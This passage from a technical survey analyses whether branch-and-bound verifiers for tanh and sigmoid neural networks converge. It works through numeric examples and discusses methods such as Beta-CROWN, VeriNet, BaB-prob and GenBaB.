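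Cutting neuron 2 at 0 as well gives four regions, two with matching signs and two with opposite signs. The table shows what happens for z₁ ≥ 0 when both neurons are then cut at 0.5. The case z₁ ≤ 0 is a mirror image, with cuts at −0.5.

| Interval of z₁ | Interval of z₂ | Inputs left | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | −0.059 |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | −0.032 |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | only 0 | 0.05 |
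| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | 0.036 |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | 0.027 |
| [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | only 0.5 | 0.05 |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | only 0.5 | 0.05 |

The children with conflicting splits still contain the cut point, because both sides of a split include it. For example, the constraints z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 leave only x = 0. The envelopes are exact there, since 0 is an end of both intervals, and the program returns the true value of 0.05. If the search instead cuts neuron 1 at 0.5 and then neuron 2 at 0, the child with z₁ ≥ 0.5 and z₂ ≤ 0 contains no inputs, and the program is infeasible because z₁ and z₂ must both equal x.

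The proof ends with ten regions, two with opposite signs and four for each case of matching signs. The largest-gap rule needs only six if it starts with neuron 1. For z₁ ≥ 0, the solution is at x = 0.534, where neuron 2 has no gap, so the rule cuts neuron 1 again, this time at 0.5. The part above 0.5 passes with a bound of 0.027. The part below has a bound of −0.005 and needs one cut of neuron 2, at 0. For z₁ ≤ 0, the rule cuts neuron 2 at 0 and then at −0.5.

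Input splitting needed only four regions. Each cut narrows the ranges of both neurons, whereas a hidden split changes the relaxation of only one. Hidden splits are at a disadvantage here because there is just one input.

A constraint that linked the two neurons would make all these cuts unnecessary, since a₁ = a₂ settles the property at the root. Shmuel and Katz compute linear inequalities that involve several neurons at once. To limit computation, they do so only for a small set of neurons, chosen with heuristics designed for selecting splits. They added the method to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. The modified verifier solved 49% more queries than the original and took 17% less time. Such inequalities can be combined with splitting, and the convergence proof still holds because they only tighten the program.

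### Refining sigmoids from spurious counterexamples

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) use failed proofs to choose where to refine. They study classifiers whose input images come from a generative model, which can represent changes such as fog or blur. The generative model's last layer has one sigmoid for each pixel value, 784 for MNIST's handwritten digits and 3,072 for CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. The other activations are ReLUs.

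Their method works as follows.

1. Enclose each sigmoid between a lower and an upper line.
2. Give the relaxed network to Marabou, which treats the affine layers and ReLUs exactly. Marabou either proves the property or returns values x̂, ẑ and â that violate it.
3. If âᵢ = σ(ẑᵢ) for every sigmoid, the counterexample is real and the search ends.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Add a tighter bound to some of the sigmoids where the two values differ, and return to step 2.

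Each new bound consists of two line segments that meet on the curve at (ẑᵢ, σ(ẑᵢ)). It lies below the curve if âᵢ was too low and above it if âᵢ was too high. The slopes depend on where ẑᵢ lies relative to the sigmoid's inflection point. Sometimes the two segments form a single tangent, which excludes the spurious point without a case split, like the lines that Couenne adds. In other cases, Marabou may have to consider zᵢ ≤ ẑᵢ and zᵢ ≥ ẑᵢ separately, and the refinement then acts like a split at the relaxed solution.

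The method goes through the sigmoids in turn rather than ranking them by their gaps. It adds at most 30 new bounds in the first round, and this limit doubles in each later round. Wu and colleagues also tried adding bounds with two or three segments to every sigmoid from the start, but this did worse than refinement on demand. For one pair of MNIST networks, the largest perturbation they could verify averaged 0.137 with these bounds, 0.157 with refinement on demand, and 0.139 with the initial lines and Marabou's search but no refinement.

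Wu and colleagues prove that a positive answer is correct and that each refinement keeps every true run of the network while excluding the latest spurious counterexample. They call this "guaranteeing progress" in their abstract. They do not prove that the loop terminates, and infinitely many other spurious counterexamples could remain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the refinement result, again as a statement of soundness.

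The slope argument behind Falk and Soland's rule would prove termination for a positive margin if we also assume that Marabou solves every refined problem exactly and that no segment or sigmoid has a slope steeper than some fixed K. A new bound is exact at ẑᵢ, so its gap at any other point is at most 2K times the distance to ẑᵢ. Once a sigmoid has been refined at each of its spurious points, those on the same side of the curve with gaps of at least ε must therefore be at least ε/(2K) apart, and only finitely many fit in a bounded interval. By the eighth round the limit on new bounds is 3,840, enough to refine every sigmoid of the CIFAR-10 models, so from then on all the gaps tend to zero and the limit argument applies. If slopes can be arbitrarily steep, the argument fails for the same reason as on flattened simplices.

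The experiments do not test this long-run behaviour, because the verified cases needed an average of only 0.6 to 4.5 rounds of refinement, depending on the networks. They show that refinement helps where a fixed relaxation stops making progress. On 35 sigmoid problems from a 2021 verification competition, the verifier α,β-CROWN solved 29 and stopped before its time limit on the other six. The refinement method solved one of those six.

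One of the results is doubtful. Wu and colleagues also combined their method with PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes groups of neurons together, and tested it on 100 MNIST images for each of four sigmoid networks. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, compared the results with a projected gradient descent attack, which searches for a counterexample by repeatedly changing the input in the direction that most weakens the network's prediction of the correct label. A sound verifier cannot verify an image on which the attack succeeds, so the number of remaining images is an upper limit on how many it can verify.

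| Sigmoid network | Verified by PRIMA | Verified with refinement | Upper limit from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 100 neurons | 52 | 65 | 93 |
| 9 layers of 100 neurons | 57 | 96 | 92 |
| 6 layers of 200 neurons | 65 | 75 | 99 |
| Small convolutional network | 56 | 63 | 97 |

For the nine-layer network, the 96 verified images exceed the limit of 92, so at least four of the proofs must be wrong. The increase from 57 to 96 is also much larger than on any other network. The other three results are well within their limits.

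The soundness theorems do not rule this out, because they cover the algorithm, not its implementation. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested several verifiers on networks trained to contain counterexamples that attacks rarely find. On one tanh network, the 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported all ten such cases as verified, while the 2024 version verified none of them. Neither version gave a false proof on the benchmark's sigmoid networks, so the test does not explain the 96.

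## Splitting hidden neurons when the bound ignores the splits

The convergence proof for the linear program holds only because the program includes the split constraints. Many verifiers instead use bound propagation, which a graphics processor can run on hundreds of regions at once. But plain bound propagation omits these constraints, so a search that splits the same neurons at the same points can stall.

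### How bound propagation works

Given an interval for every pre-activation and lines that bound tanh from below and above on each interval, the verifier computes a lower bound on the output h in five steps.

1. Write h as a constant plus a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. This gives a linear lower bound on h in the pre-activations of that layer.
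3. Replace each pre-activation with its constant plus its weighted sum of outputs from the layer before. This step is exact.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain, so that h(x) ≥ p·x + q.
5. Minimise p·x + q over the input box B. Each input goes to the lower end of its interval if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative.

The intermediate bounds come from the same procedure, with a pre-activation in place of h.

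Splitting a hidden neuron narrows an interval and so changes the lines in step 2, but step 5 still minimises over all of B, including inputs outside the region, where the lines may not be valid. The result is a correct lower bound for the region, because the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, but it may be far too low. *Closing the Loop* notes that naive neuron splits may not tighten these bounds, because bound propagation treats each neuron independently and cannot pass on the split constraints.

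*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two inputs x and y in [−1, 1]. Bound propagation gives the interval [−2, 2] for a neuron that receives x + y, and it cannot take account of a split constraint x − y ≥ 0 from another neuron. The interval is still exact in this case, because x + y takes every value from −2 to 2 even when x ≥ y. But if the neuron received y − x/2, the constraint would lower its maximum from 1.5 to 0.5, and plain bound propagation would still give 1.5.

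### An empty region that the search never discards

In the two-neuron example, both pre-activations equal x, so the region with z₁ in [−1, −0.5] and z₂ in [0.5, 1] contains no inputs and the linear program is infeasible there.

Bound propagation needs a lower line for tanh(z₁) and an upper line for tanh(z₂). Since tanh is convex on the first interval and concave on the second, both lines can be tangents at the midpoints:

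tanh(z₁) ≥ 0.597z₁ − 0.188 and tanh(z₂) ≤ 0.597z₂ + 0.188.

Substituting x for both pre-activations cancels the terms in x, so the bound is 0.05 − 0.375 = −0.325 for every x. Because it is negative, the search keeps the region and splits it again.

Further splits make the bound worse. Along the path towards z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1, the tangents approach 0.420z₁ − 0.342 and 0.420z₂ + 0.342, and the bound falls towards −0.633. The bound is also negative in the earlier regions on this path. With cuts at 0 and then at −0.5 and 0.5, starting with neuron 1 each time, the bounds from the root onwards are −0.059, −0.103, −0.088, −0.396 and −0.325. A search that keeps the parent's bound whenever the new one is lower stalls permanently at −0.059, even though the property holds with a margin of 0.05.

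Choosing other tangents does not help. For any tangent points in [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1], the difference between the two lines at x = 0, plus 0.05, is at most −0.088. The point x = 0 is outside the region, but step 5 includes it.

The search can still discard some regions whose splits contradict each other. For z₁ in [0.5, 1] and z₂ in [−1, −0.5], the lines are chords and the bound is 0.375, so the search discards the region without detecting that it is empty. It also discards the regions in which both neurons have the interval [0, 0.5] or both have [0.5, 1], because the slopes nearly cancel.

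A search can also stall on regions that contain inputs. When the intervals on a path shrink to points, the lines approach the tangents at those points. The bound then approaches the minimum, over all of B, of the network with tanh replaced by these tangents. This linear network may agree with h at an input in the region and still be negative elsewhere in B.

For example, let h(x) = tanh(x) + 0.8 on [−1, 1]. Its minimum is 0.038, so the property h > 0 holds. At the root, the lower line −0.0546 + 0.816x for tanh gives a bound of −0.071 on h. Suppose the verifier repeatedly halves the neuron's interval, keeps the half that ends at zero, and uses the tangent at its midpoint, but still minimises over the whole box. The bound is −0.055 for [−1, 0], −0.150 for [−0.5, 0] and −0.186 for [−0.25, 0], and it tends to −0.2, although h is at least 0.555 on [−0.25, 0]. The tangent at −1 would have proved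 the property at the root, but no tangent with its point of contact in [−0.25, 0] gives a positive bound over the whole box.

### The same failure in ReLU networks

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, proved that branch-and-bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete for ReLU networks, meaning that it may fail to decide a property however long it runs. Their counterexample is

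f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x) on [−1, 1],

again with two separate neurons, and the property is f ≥ 0. Splitting both neurons at 0 gives four regions, in each of which both activations are linear.

| Sign of z₁ | Sign of z₂ | Output after the splits | Lower bound over [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonnegative | nonnegative | x − x | 0 |
| negative | negative | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| negative | nonnegative | 0 − x | −1 |
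| nonnegative | negative | x − 0 | −1 |

The two regions with opposite signs are empty, but bound propagation gives them a bound of −1, and no neurons are left to split. The zero margin is not the cause, because adding 0.05 to the output only raises these bounds to −0.95.

Xu and colleagues also proved that the search is complete if it uses a linear program to check every region it can no longer split. In such a region, the sign of every pre-activation is fixed and the network is linear, so the program determines exactly whether any input satisfies all the splits. If one does, bound propagation gives the exact minimum of the linear function over a set that contains the region, and a linear program gives the exact minimum over the region itself.

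The second of these calculations matters, although the theorem of Xu and colleagues asks only for the detection of empty regions. Take

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x) + 0.1 on [−1, 1],

which is never below 0.1. Suppose the search splits the first neuron and then the second. The region where both pre-activations are nonnegative is not empty, and the output there is x + 0.1. Bound propagation minimises this over the whole box and gets −0.9, so the property remains undecided even after a linear program has removed the empty regions. The published algorithm avoids the problem because its linear programs compute bounds as well as testing for emptiness.

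That algorithm uses linear programs sparingly, solving one for each undecided region when 12,000 have accumulated. If this settles a region, the algorithm tries the parent region next, and settling the parent removes all its descendants. On the deepest of three networks that classify small colour photographs, the algorithm took 82 seconds on average, compared with 2,855 seconds for a search that chose neurons by a similar rule but used linear programs throughout. It examined 1,439 regions, compared with 365 for the other search, but spent far less time on each.

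Splitting never makes a tanh neuron linear, so a tanh network has no final regions to check. Solving linear programs occasionally can still prevent a stall if the search does so infinitely often on every infinite path and the splitting rule shrinks every pre-activation interval to a point. This is enough because the limit argument for the linear program only requires the relaxation gaps to vanish along a subsequence.

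### Adding the splits with multipliers

Beta-CROWN puts the split constraints into bound propagation itself. After step 2 has produced a linear function of a layer's pre-activations, it adds one term for each split in that layer:

- β(z − c) for a constraint z ≤ c,
- β(c − z) for a constraint z ≥ c.

Each β is a nonnegative Lagrange multiplier. Inside the region, the added terms are zero or negative, so the function remains a lower bound on h. At inputs that violate a constraint, that constraint's term is positive and raises the function. The later steps carry the new terms back to the inputs along with the rest of the function.

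For a network with one hidden layer, let sᵢ be 1 for a constraint zᵢ ≤ cᵢ and −1 for zᵢ ≥ cᵢ. Step 5 then computes

g(β) = minimum over x in B of p·x + q + Σ βᵢsᵢ(zᵢ(x) − cᵢ).

At any input in the region, the expression is at most p·x + q, which is at most h(x). So for any nonnegative multipliers β, g(β) is at most the minimum of h over the region. The function g is concave because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in β, so gradient ascent can search for its maximum without getting stuck at a lower local maximum.

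In the contradictory region, the constraints are z₁ ≤ −0.5 and z₂ ≥ 0.5. With a multiplier of 0.4 on each, the extra terms are

0.4(x + 0.5) + 0.4(0.5 − x) = 0.4.

The bound rises from −0.325 to 0.075, and the search discards the region. Each multiplier tilts a line about the cut point. The lower line for the first neuron now has slope 0.997 instead of 0.597, so it is looser on [−1, −0.5] but higher at the inputs the split excludes.

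The two multipliers have to work together. In general, the bound is

−0.325 + (β₁ + β₂)/2 − |β₁ − β₂|,

so setting β₁ to 0.4 and leaving β₂ at zero lowers it to −0.525. If both grow equally, the bound increases without limit. Wang and colleagues use this general fact to detect empty regions: when a linear program is infeasible, its dual, which here is the maximisation over the multipliers, is unbounded.

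For ReLU networks, they prove that the best multipliers and the best slopes for the lower lines give exactly the value of the linear program with the same intermediate bounds. Bound propagation can do better than that program because it can also adjust the multipliers and slopes used to compute the intermediate bounds, which a linear program must hold fixed. Shi and colleagues use the same multipliers for tanh and other activations in GenBaB.

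On the deep network from the previous comparison, with the same heuristic for choosing neurons, Beta-CROWN needed an average of 205 regions and 6.1 seconds, while the verifier of Xu and colleagues needed 2,455 regions and 106 seconds on the same 100 properties. On the smallest network, Beta-CROWN examined more regions (509,609 against 119,523) but took a third of the time, and it left 6% of the properties undecided after an hour, compared with 17% for the other verifier. The times come from separate publications, so different hardware may explain part of the gap.

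### Stopping the ascent early

Beta-CROWN runs only a few steps of gradient ascent in each region. Stopping early cannot produce a false proof, since every nonnegative choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. But the bound may be looser than the linear program's, and an empty region may keep a negative bound.

In this example, the ascent starts from zero in every region and takes three steps of size 0.1. When all inputs tie for the minimum, it computes the gradient at the centre of the box. The table shows the contradictory regions in which both neurons have been cut the same number of times.

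| Interval of z₁ | Interval of z₂ | No multipliers | Three steps | Both multipliers 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −0.5] | [0.5, 1] | −0.325 | −0.175 | 0.075 |
| [−1, −0.75] | [0.75, 1] | −0.475 | −0.137 | 0.125 |
| [−1, −0.875] | [0.875, 1] | −0.554 | −0.094 | 0.146 |
| limit | limit | −0.633 | −0.033 | 0.167 |

The three-step bounds improve but never become positive. The regions in between, where one neuron has had an extra cut, have even lower bounds, so the search stalls. Seven steps would have been enough to discard the first region in the table.

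Starting each region from its parent's multipliers also helps, because progress then accumulates along the path. If the search cuts both neurons at once, the multipliers reach 0.15 in the first region and 0.375 in the second, where the bound is 0.088.

The search can be finite even if the ascent does not fully converge. Suppose the splitting rule shrinks every pre-activation interval, and the ascent comes within δ of the linear program's value whenever that program has a solution and exceeds zero whenever it has none. The search then proves every property whose margin is greater than δ. A fixed number of ascent steps does not guarantee this, as the table shows. The largest-gap splitting rule also uses the linear program's solution, which the ascent does not directly provide. Always halving the widest interval works without that solution.

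### Turning hidden splits into input constraints

Another fix is to translate a hidden split into a smaller input box, so that step 5 needs no multipliers. *Closing the Loop* does this for constraints placed directly on an input, since cutting a box parallel to one of its sides leaves a box. In the two-neuron example, both pre-activations equal the input, so the constraint z₁ ≤ −0.5 reduces the box to [−1, −0.5]. Adding z₂ ≥ 0.5 then makes the box empty.

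When a neuron combines several inputs, its constraint can still narrow the interval of each one. Suppose both neurons receive x₁ + x₂, with each input in [−1, 1], and the splits require this sum to be at most −0.5 for one neuron and at least 0.5 for the other. Since x₂ is at least −1, the first constraint implies that x₁ is at most 0.5. The same calculation for the other constraint and the other input reduces the box to [−0.5, 0.5]². A second round reduces it to the point (0, 0), and a third shows that the region is empty.

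With three inputs, the method fails at the first step. If x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ −0.5, the other two inputs can add up to −2, so the constraint only implies x₁ ≤ 1.5, which does not shrink the interval for x₁. Repeating the step therefore never exposes the contradiction. The multipliers still work, because the terms β(z + 0.5) and β(0.5 − z) add up to β however many inputs z contains.

CLIPPER, the verifier in *Closing the Loop*, also makes some interior splits act on a box. It analyses a physical system that a network controls over many time steps, and it can split the system's state at an intermediate step. Each part then becomes the starting box for the remaining steps. In tests on two systems with 96 regions each, this gave final sets smaller in volume by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 than splitting only the initial state, but took 25% and 15% longer.

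Restarting from an intermediate box loses the dependencies between its coordinates that earlier steps established. In the two-neuron example, the method would let z₁ and z₂ vary independently. With the midpoint tangents, the contradictory region would get a bound of −1.52, which is worse than the −0.325 from ignoring the splits.

### Half-spaces for deeper neurons

A split on a first-layer neuron corresponds exactly to a half-space of inputs, because the neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the input. For a deeper neuron with pre-activation z, bound propagation provides two linear functions with l(x) ≤ z ≤ u(x). The region where z ≥ 0 therefore contains the region where l(x) ≥ 0 and lies inside the region where u(x) ≥ 0. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) use such inequalities in *BaB-prob* to construct one polyhedron inside the split region and another that contains it.

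They want to show that a ReLU network's output is positive with at least a given probability when the input is random. For each region, they use the inner polyhedron and the lower bound on the output to compute a lower bound on the probability that the input lies in the region and the output is positive. They use the outer polyhedron and the upper bound on the output to compute an upper bound on the same probability. An empty region defined by contradictory first-layer splits gets probability zero, so it doesn't cause a stall.

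Their Proposition 2 shows that the gap between the two probabilities after a split is at least the probability that l(x) < 0 ≤ u(x), the outer inequalities for the other splits hold, and the upper bound on the output is positive. Inputs for which the linear functions leave the sign of z undecided therefore keep the gap above zero even after a split has fixed that sign.

The second-layer neuron on which DCut failed is an extreme case. Its linear bounds don't determine the sign of z at any input, so the half-space for z ≥ 0 excludes no inputs. If the search splits the two first-layer neurons first, both linear bounds equal z wherever the splits are consistent, and a split at z = 0 then separates the inputs exactly.

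One of the two splitting rules that Wang and Tsiotras propose therefore finishes each layer before starting the next. The other favours neurons whose splits should improve the output bound most, but rejects those whose sign is too likely to be undecided. On a fully connected digit classifier with ten hidden layers of 256 neurons, the layer-by-layer rule solved 97% of the problems within two minutes and the other rule solved 63%. On a convolutional network with 32 channels, the layer-by-layer rule solved 53% and the other rule 83%.

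Both rules eventually close the gap in a ReLU network, because a region needs no relaxation once all its neurons are settled. The proof covers piecewise linear activations but not tanh, because splitting a tanh neuron never removes its relaxation entirely.

The experiments also compare hidden splits with PV, an earlier method that splits the inputs. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, PV solved 92% of the problems and the two hidden-splitting rules each solved 48%. On image classifiers from the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which have 3,072 inputs, PV solved 7% and the hidden-splitting rules solved 52% and 57%.

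## VeriNet: splitting the neuron with the largest error

A verifier can enforce split constraints without solving a linear program over the whole network. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) introduced VeriNet, which expresses its bounds in terms of the inputs and then solves a linear program in the inputs alone. For an image of 784 pixels and a network with 3,000 hidden neurons, that program has 784 variables, while a program over the whole network would have 6,784.

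### One equation and a list of errors

VeriNet bounds each activation between a lower and an upper line but carries only the lower line forward through the network. For each neuron k, it stores a linear function qₖ(x), the pre-activation k would have if every earlier neuron's output lay on its lower line. For each earlier neuron i, it also stores an error, the most that this pre-activation could change if neuron i's output moved to its upper line. The calculation for a layer has four steps.

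1. Add the negative errors to qₖ for a lower bound on the pre-activation, and the positive errors for an upper bound.
2. Minimise the lower bound and maximise the upper bound over the input box B. This gives the interval [l, u] on which VeriNet builds the neuron's two lines.
3. Put qₖ through the lower line and multiply the existing errors by its slope. Add a new error εₖ, the largest distance between the two lines on [l, u].
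4. Multiply the functions and errors by the weights of the next layer.

At the output, this gives a function q(x) and one output error for each hidden neuron. The lower bound on h is q(x) plus the sum of the output errors that are negative. In the two-neuron example, the lower lines cancel, so q(x) = 0.05. The output errors are 0.109 for neuron 1 and −0.109 for neuron 2, so the bound is again −0.059.

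VeriNet chooses each bounding line to minimise the area between the line and the curve over the interval [l, u]. The upper line is the chord if the chord stays above the curve. Otherwise it is the tangent at the midpoint of the interval. If that tangent cuts through the curve, VeriNet instead uses the tangent that meets the curve again at l. No formula gives that tangent's point of contact, so VeriNet approaches it from u in steps, each of which gives a valid line. For tanh on [−1, 1], the first two steps reach 0.534 and 0.460, close to the exact 0.458. The method in Henriksen's master's thesis (2019), *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, which has the same title as the VeriNet paper, stops after at most two steps.

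The linear program then searches B for an input that satisfies the split constraints and makes the lower bound zero or less. If no such input exists, VeriNet discards the region. Otherwise it runs the network on the input it found and, if that input is not a real counterexample, takes a few steps of gradient descent from there. This local search works very well on false properties. In the thesis's tests on fully connected ReLU networks, VeriNet found 454 counterexamples in under ten seconds altogether, and only one of them required any splitting. Local search cannot help with a true property, which has no counterexamples, so the result then depends on the splits.

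### The impact score and the cut point

Let c be the correct label and T the set of rival labels that the bounds have not yet ruled out. Write E(c, i) for the error of neuron i in the score of label c. The impact score of neuron i is

|T| · |min(E(c, i), 0)| + Σ max(E(t, i), 0), summed over the labels t in T.

VeriNet splits the neuron with the highest score, regardless of its layer. A neuron's score adds up the errors that lower the bound for the correct label or raise the bound for a rival label. The score includes the factor |T| because a higher bound for the correct label helps against every rival.

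For a ReLU, the cut is at zero. For tanh and the sigmoid, it is at the point p where the activation is halfway between its values at the ends:

tanh(p) = (tanh(l) + tanh(u))/2.

On [0, 5], this gives p = 0.549 instead of the midpoint 2.5, since tanh completes half its rise by then.

Each cut halves the range of activation values, so after k cuts the range is at most R/2ᵏ, where R is the original range. The slope of tanh on the original interval is at least some s > 0, so the width of the pre-activation interval is at most R/(s·2ᵏ), which tends to zero. The width can shrink slowly at first when s is small. For example, if a path always keeps the right-hand piece of [0, 5], the left end moves to 0.549, 0.973 and 1.354, and for a while each further cut removes only about 0.35. The interval never widens, because VeriNet stores the best bounds found so far for each neuron.

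### Complete for ReLU, only sound for tanh

Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that VeriNet is sound for all the supported activation functions, so if it returns "safe", no counterexample exists. They also prove that it is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it proves every true property after finitely many splits. A ReLU neuron has no error after it is split at zero, so the linear program is exact once the search has split all N hidden neurons on a path. The tree has at most 2ᴺ regions where all N neurons are split.

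This proof does not carry over to tanh, because a tanh neuron is still curved after a split and keeps a positive error.

The score also matters more for tanh networks than for ReLU networks. Once the search splits a ReLU neuron, that neuron's score drops to zero, so the search must move on to the others. A tanh neuron's score can stay positive after a split, and the search can then choose that same neuron at every later step. Convergence therefore depends on which errors the score counts. The paper proves neither that VeriNet converges on tanh networks nor that it can stall.

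### A neuron that always scores zero

If the score were the absolute value of a neuron's output error, all the output errors would tend to zero, by the largest-gap argument. With one hidden layer, this would guarantee convergence, because each pre-activation is an exact linear function of the inputs.

The published impact score counts errors of only one sign. Let h be the score of the correct label and let the only rival have a constant score of zero. The impact score of a neuron is then the size of its output error if that error is negative, and zero otherwise. In the two-neuron example, neuron 2 has an impact score of 0.109. Neuron 1 has a positive weight in the output, so its error is never negative and its impact score is zero in every region, however much neuron 2 has been narrowed.

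But neuron 1 still loosens the bound, because q(x) uses its lower line. VeriNet computes the interval of an unsplit neuron over the whole box B, so neuron 1 keeps its lines for [−1, 1]. At x = −1, its lower line is 0.109 below tanh. No valid upper line for neuron 2 can pass below tanh(−1), so every region that contains x = −1 has a bound of at most

0.05 − 0.109 = −0.059.

VeriNet keeps splitting neuron 2. The leftmost interval starts as [−1, 0], and its upper end then moves to −0.401, −0.649, −0.804 and so on. In exact arithmetic, the published algorithm never terminates on this example, although the property holds with a margin of 0.05.

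Henriksen describes the same score in words but prints the formula with the signs reversed. The printed formula would split only neuron 1 and stall at x = 1 instead. In this example, scoring errors of both signs would prevent the stall, and so would recomputing neuron 1's interval over the remaining inputs.

### Errors inside the network

In deeper layers, scoring both signs may not be enough. VeriNet computes the pre-activation z of a second-layer neuron only to within an error, so it replaces the split constraint z ≤ p with the requirement that the lower bound on z is at most p, and z ≥ p with the requirement that the upper bound is at least p. Every input in the region meets these requirements, but inputs outside it can meet them too, and the neuron's lines need not be valid there.

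For example, let a = tanh(x) be the output of a first-layer neuron, with x in [−1, 1], and let two second-layer neurons both receive 8a. The output is

h = tanh(8a) − tanh(8a) + 0.05.

Consider the region where the first of these pre-activations is at most −0.4 and the second is at least 0.4. It is empty, because the two are equal. But each has an error of 8 × 0.109 ≈ 0.874 from the first-layer neuron, so VeriNet's constraints become

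6.53x − 0.437 ≤ −0.4 and 6.53x + 0.437 ≥ 0.4.

Every x between −0.0057 and 0.0057 satisfies both. If further splits shrink the two intervals to the points −0.4 and 0.4, the bound tends to −0.025.

All the output errors vanish in this limit. The second-layer neurons' output errors vanish because the neurons' intervals shrink. The first-layer neuron's output error is 0.874 times the difference between the slopes of the two second-layer lines, and this difference tends to zero. The errors of 0.874 inside the network remain, but the score does not measure them. The example does not prove that VeriNet would follow this path forever, since even a small difference in slope can give the first-layer neuron a positive score.

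Branch-and-bound converges if the distance εᵢ between the two lines tends to zero for every neuron i on every infinite path. The errors inside the network and at the output are the εᵢ multiplied by fixed weights and by slopes of at most 1, so they also tend to zero. At the linear program's solution, each qₖ therefore comes arbitrarily close to the interval for which neuron k's lines were constructed, and the limit argument for the program over the whole network applies again.

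Splitting the neuron with the largest εᵢ would meet this condition, by the largest-gap argument. But some of the neurons chosen this way would hardly affect the output, so a practical rule might choose by largest εᵢ only at regular intervals and use the impact score otherwise.

In *DEEPSPLIT*, a 2021 successor for ReLU networks, Henriksen and Lomuscio improve both the constraints and the score. They write a neuron's output as its lower line plus θ times its error, with the same θ between 0 and 1 wherever that output appears. In the example, both second-layer pre-activations then equal the same expression, which cannot be both at most −0.4 and at least 0.4, so the program detects that the region is empty. This encoding is not specific to ReLU.

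The 2020 score measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output, and the new score adds its indirect effect, an estimate of how much a split would tighten the lines of later neurons. On a ReLU network with two layers of 256 neurons, restoring the old constraints made the search explore almost ten times as many branches and take almost six times as long. Leaving out the indirect effect made it explore 20 times as many branches and take nearly 14 times as long. Henriksen and Lomuscio left sigmoid and tanh networks to future work.

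### The "underflow" verdict

Besides "safe", "unsafe" and "timeout", VeriNet can return "underflow", which means that it has split all the neurons as far as floating-point precision allows without reaching a decision. A path that would be endless in exact arithmetic can therefore end on a computer. In the stalled two-neuron search, about 25 cuts would reduce the activation range of neuron 2 to the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, and the property, though true, would still be unproved.

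Neurify, an earlier verifier for ReLU networks, can report underflow for a reason other than precision. On a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLU neurons, it skips the convolutional layers when splitting, so their relaxation gaps never close. Henriksen and Lomuscio tested 50 images at each of several perturbation sizes. At a size of 5, with pixel values up to 255, Neurify reported underflow on 11 images, while VeriNet left 6 undecided. At a size of 10, the numbers were 45 and 43.

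The soundness theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not account for rounding errors. Henriksen estimates that allowing for worst-case rounding in one matrix multiplication in a moderately large network would widen the bounds by about 2, enough to make many properties unprovable. VeriNet therefore does not fully guard against these errors.

### The sigmoid and tanh experiment

Henriksen and Lomuscio tested VeriNet on one sigmoid and one tanh digit classifier, each with 3,000 hidden neurons, and set a limit of one hour per image. They found no other verifier with iterative refinement that could handle sigmoid or tanh networks of this size, so they compared it with DeepPoly, which computes a single bound by propagation, without splitting. VeriNet verified considerably more images on both networks.

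VeriNet had most of this advantage even without splitting. Henriksen reports that it verified many more images than DeepPoly before any split, taking at most 0.28 seconds for each, compared with more than 8 seconds for DeepPoly. Some of the difference arises because DeepPoly also allows for rounding errors. At the largest perturbation, 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, VeriNet verified 95 of 97 images on the sigmoid network using the new lines without splitting, compared with 23 using a simpler choice of lines. An hour of splitting could therefore verify at most two more images.

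The experiment is therefore good evidence for the choice of lines but gives almost no evidence about whether the splitting converges. Testing convergence would require properties that are known to be true but that the root bound fails to prove.

### Cutting according to the parent's lines

*Verification Based Trustworthiness Assurance for Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, 2024) describes a 2023 branch-and-bound framework that uses a different splitting rule for sigmoid-like activations. The framework divides the activation function into several segments, based on the linear relaxation in the parent region and on where the curve is convex or concave. Each segment gets its own lower and upper linear bounds.

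This design makes the search monotone, so a split cannot loosen the bounds. VeriNet's cut does not guarantee this, because a new tangent can be lower than the parent's line at some inputs, as happened in the contradictory regions of the two-neuron example. Keeping the parent's value also prevents the output bound from loosening, but the stall at −0.059 shows that the search can still fail to converge. Xue reports that the method gives more precise results than existing methods for sigmoid-like networks and that its branching strategy reduces the size of the search tree. As with VeriNet, convergence would also require the strategy to return to every neuron whose relaxation still affects the bound.

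## GenBaB: stored bounds and neurons that are never split

GenBaB (Shi et al., TACAS 2025) estimates how much a split would raise the output bound, whereas VeriNet scores a neuron by the error it contributes. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2023 and 2024. It can split any quantity that enters a nonlinear operation, such as the multiplications in some recurrent networks. In a sigmoid or tanh network, these quantities are the pre-activations.

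The search has four steps.

1. Run bound propagation once over the whole input box. Store an interval for every pre-activation, along with the linear functions of the inputs that bound it. If the output bound is positive, stop.
2. Otherwise take a region, score the possible splits and choose a neuron. Look up the cut point in a table.
3. In each child, narrow the interval of the split neuron and compute new lines for it. Add the split constraint with a multiplier, as in Beta-CROWN.
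4. Compute the output bound of each child. Discard the child if the bound is positive, and otherwise return it to the pool.

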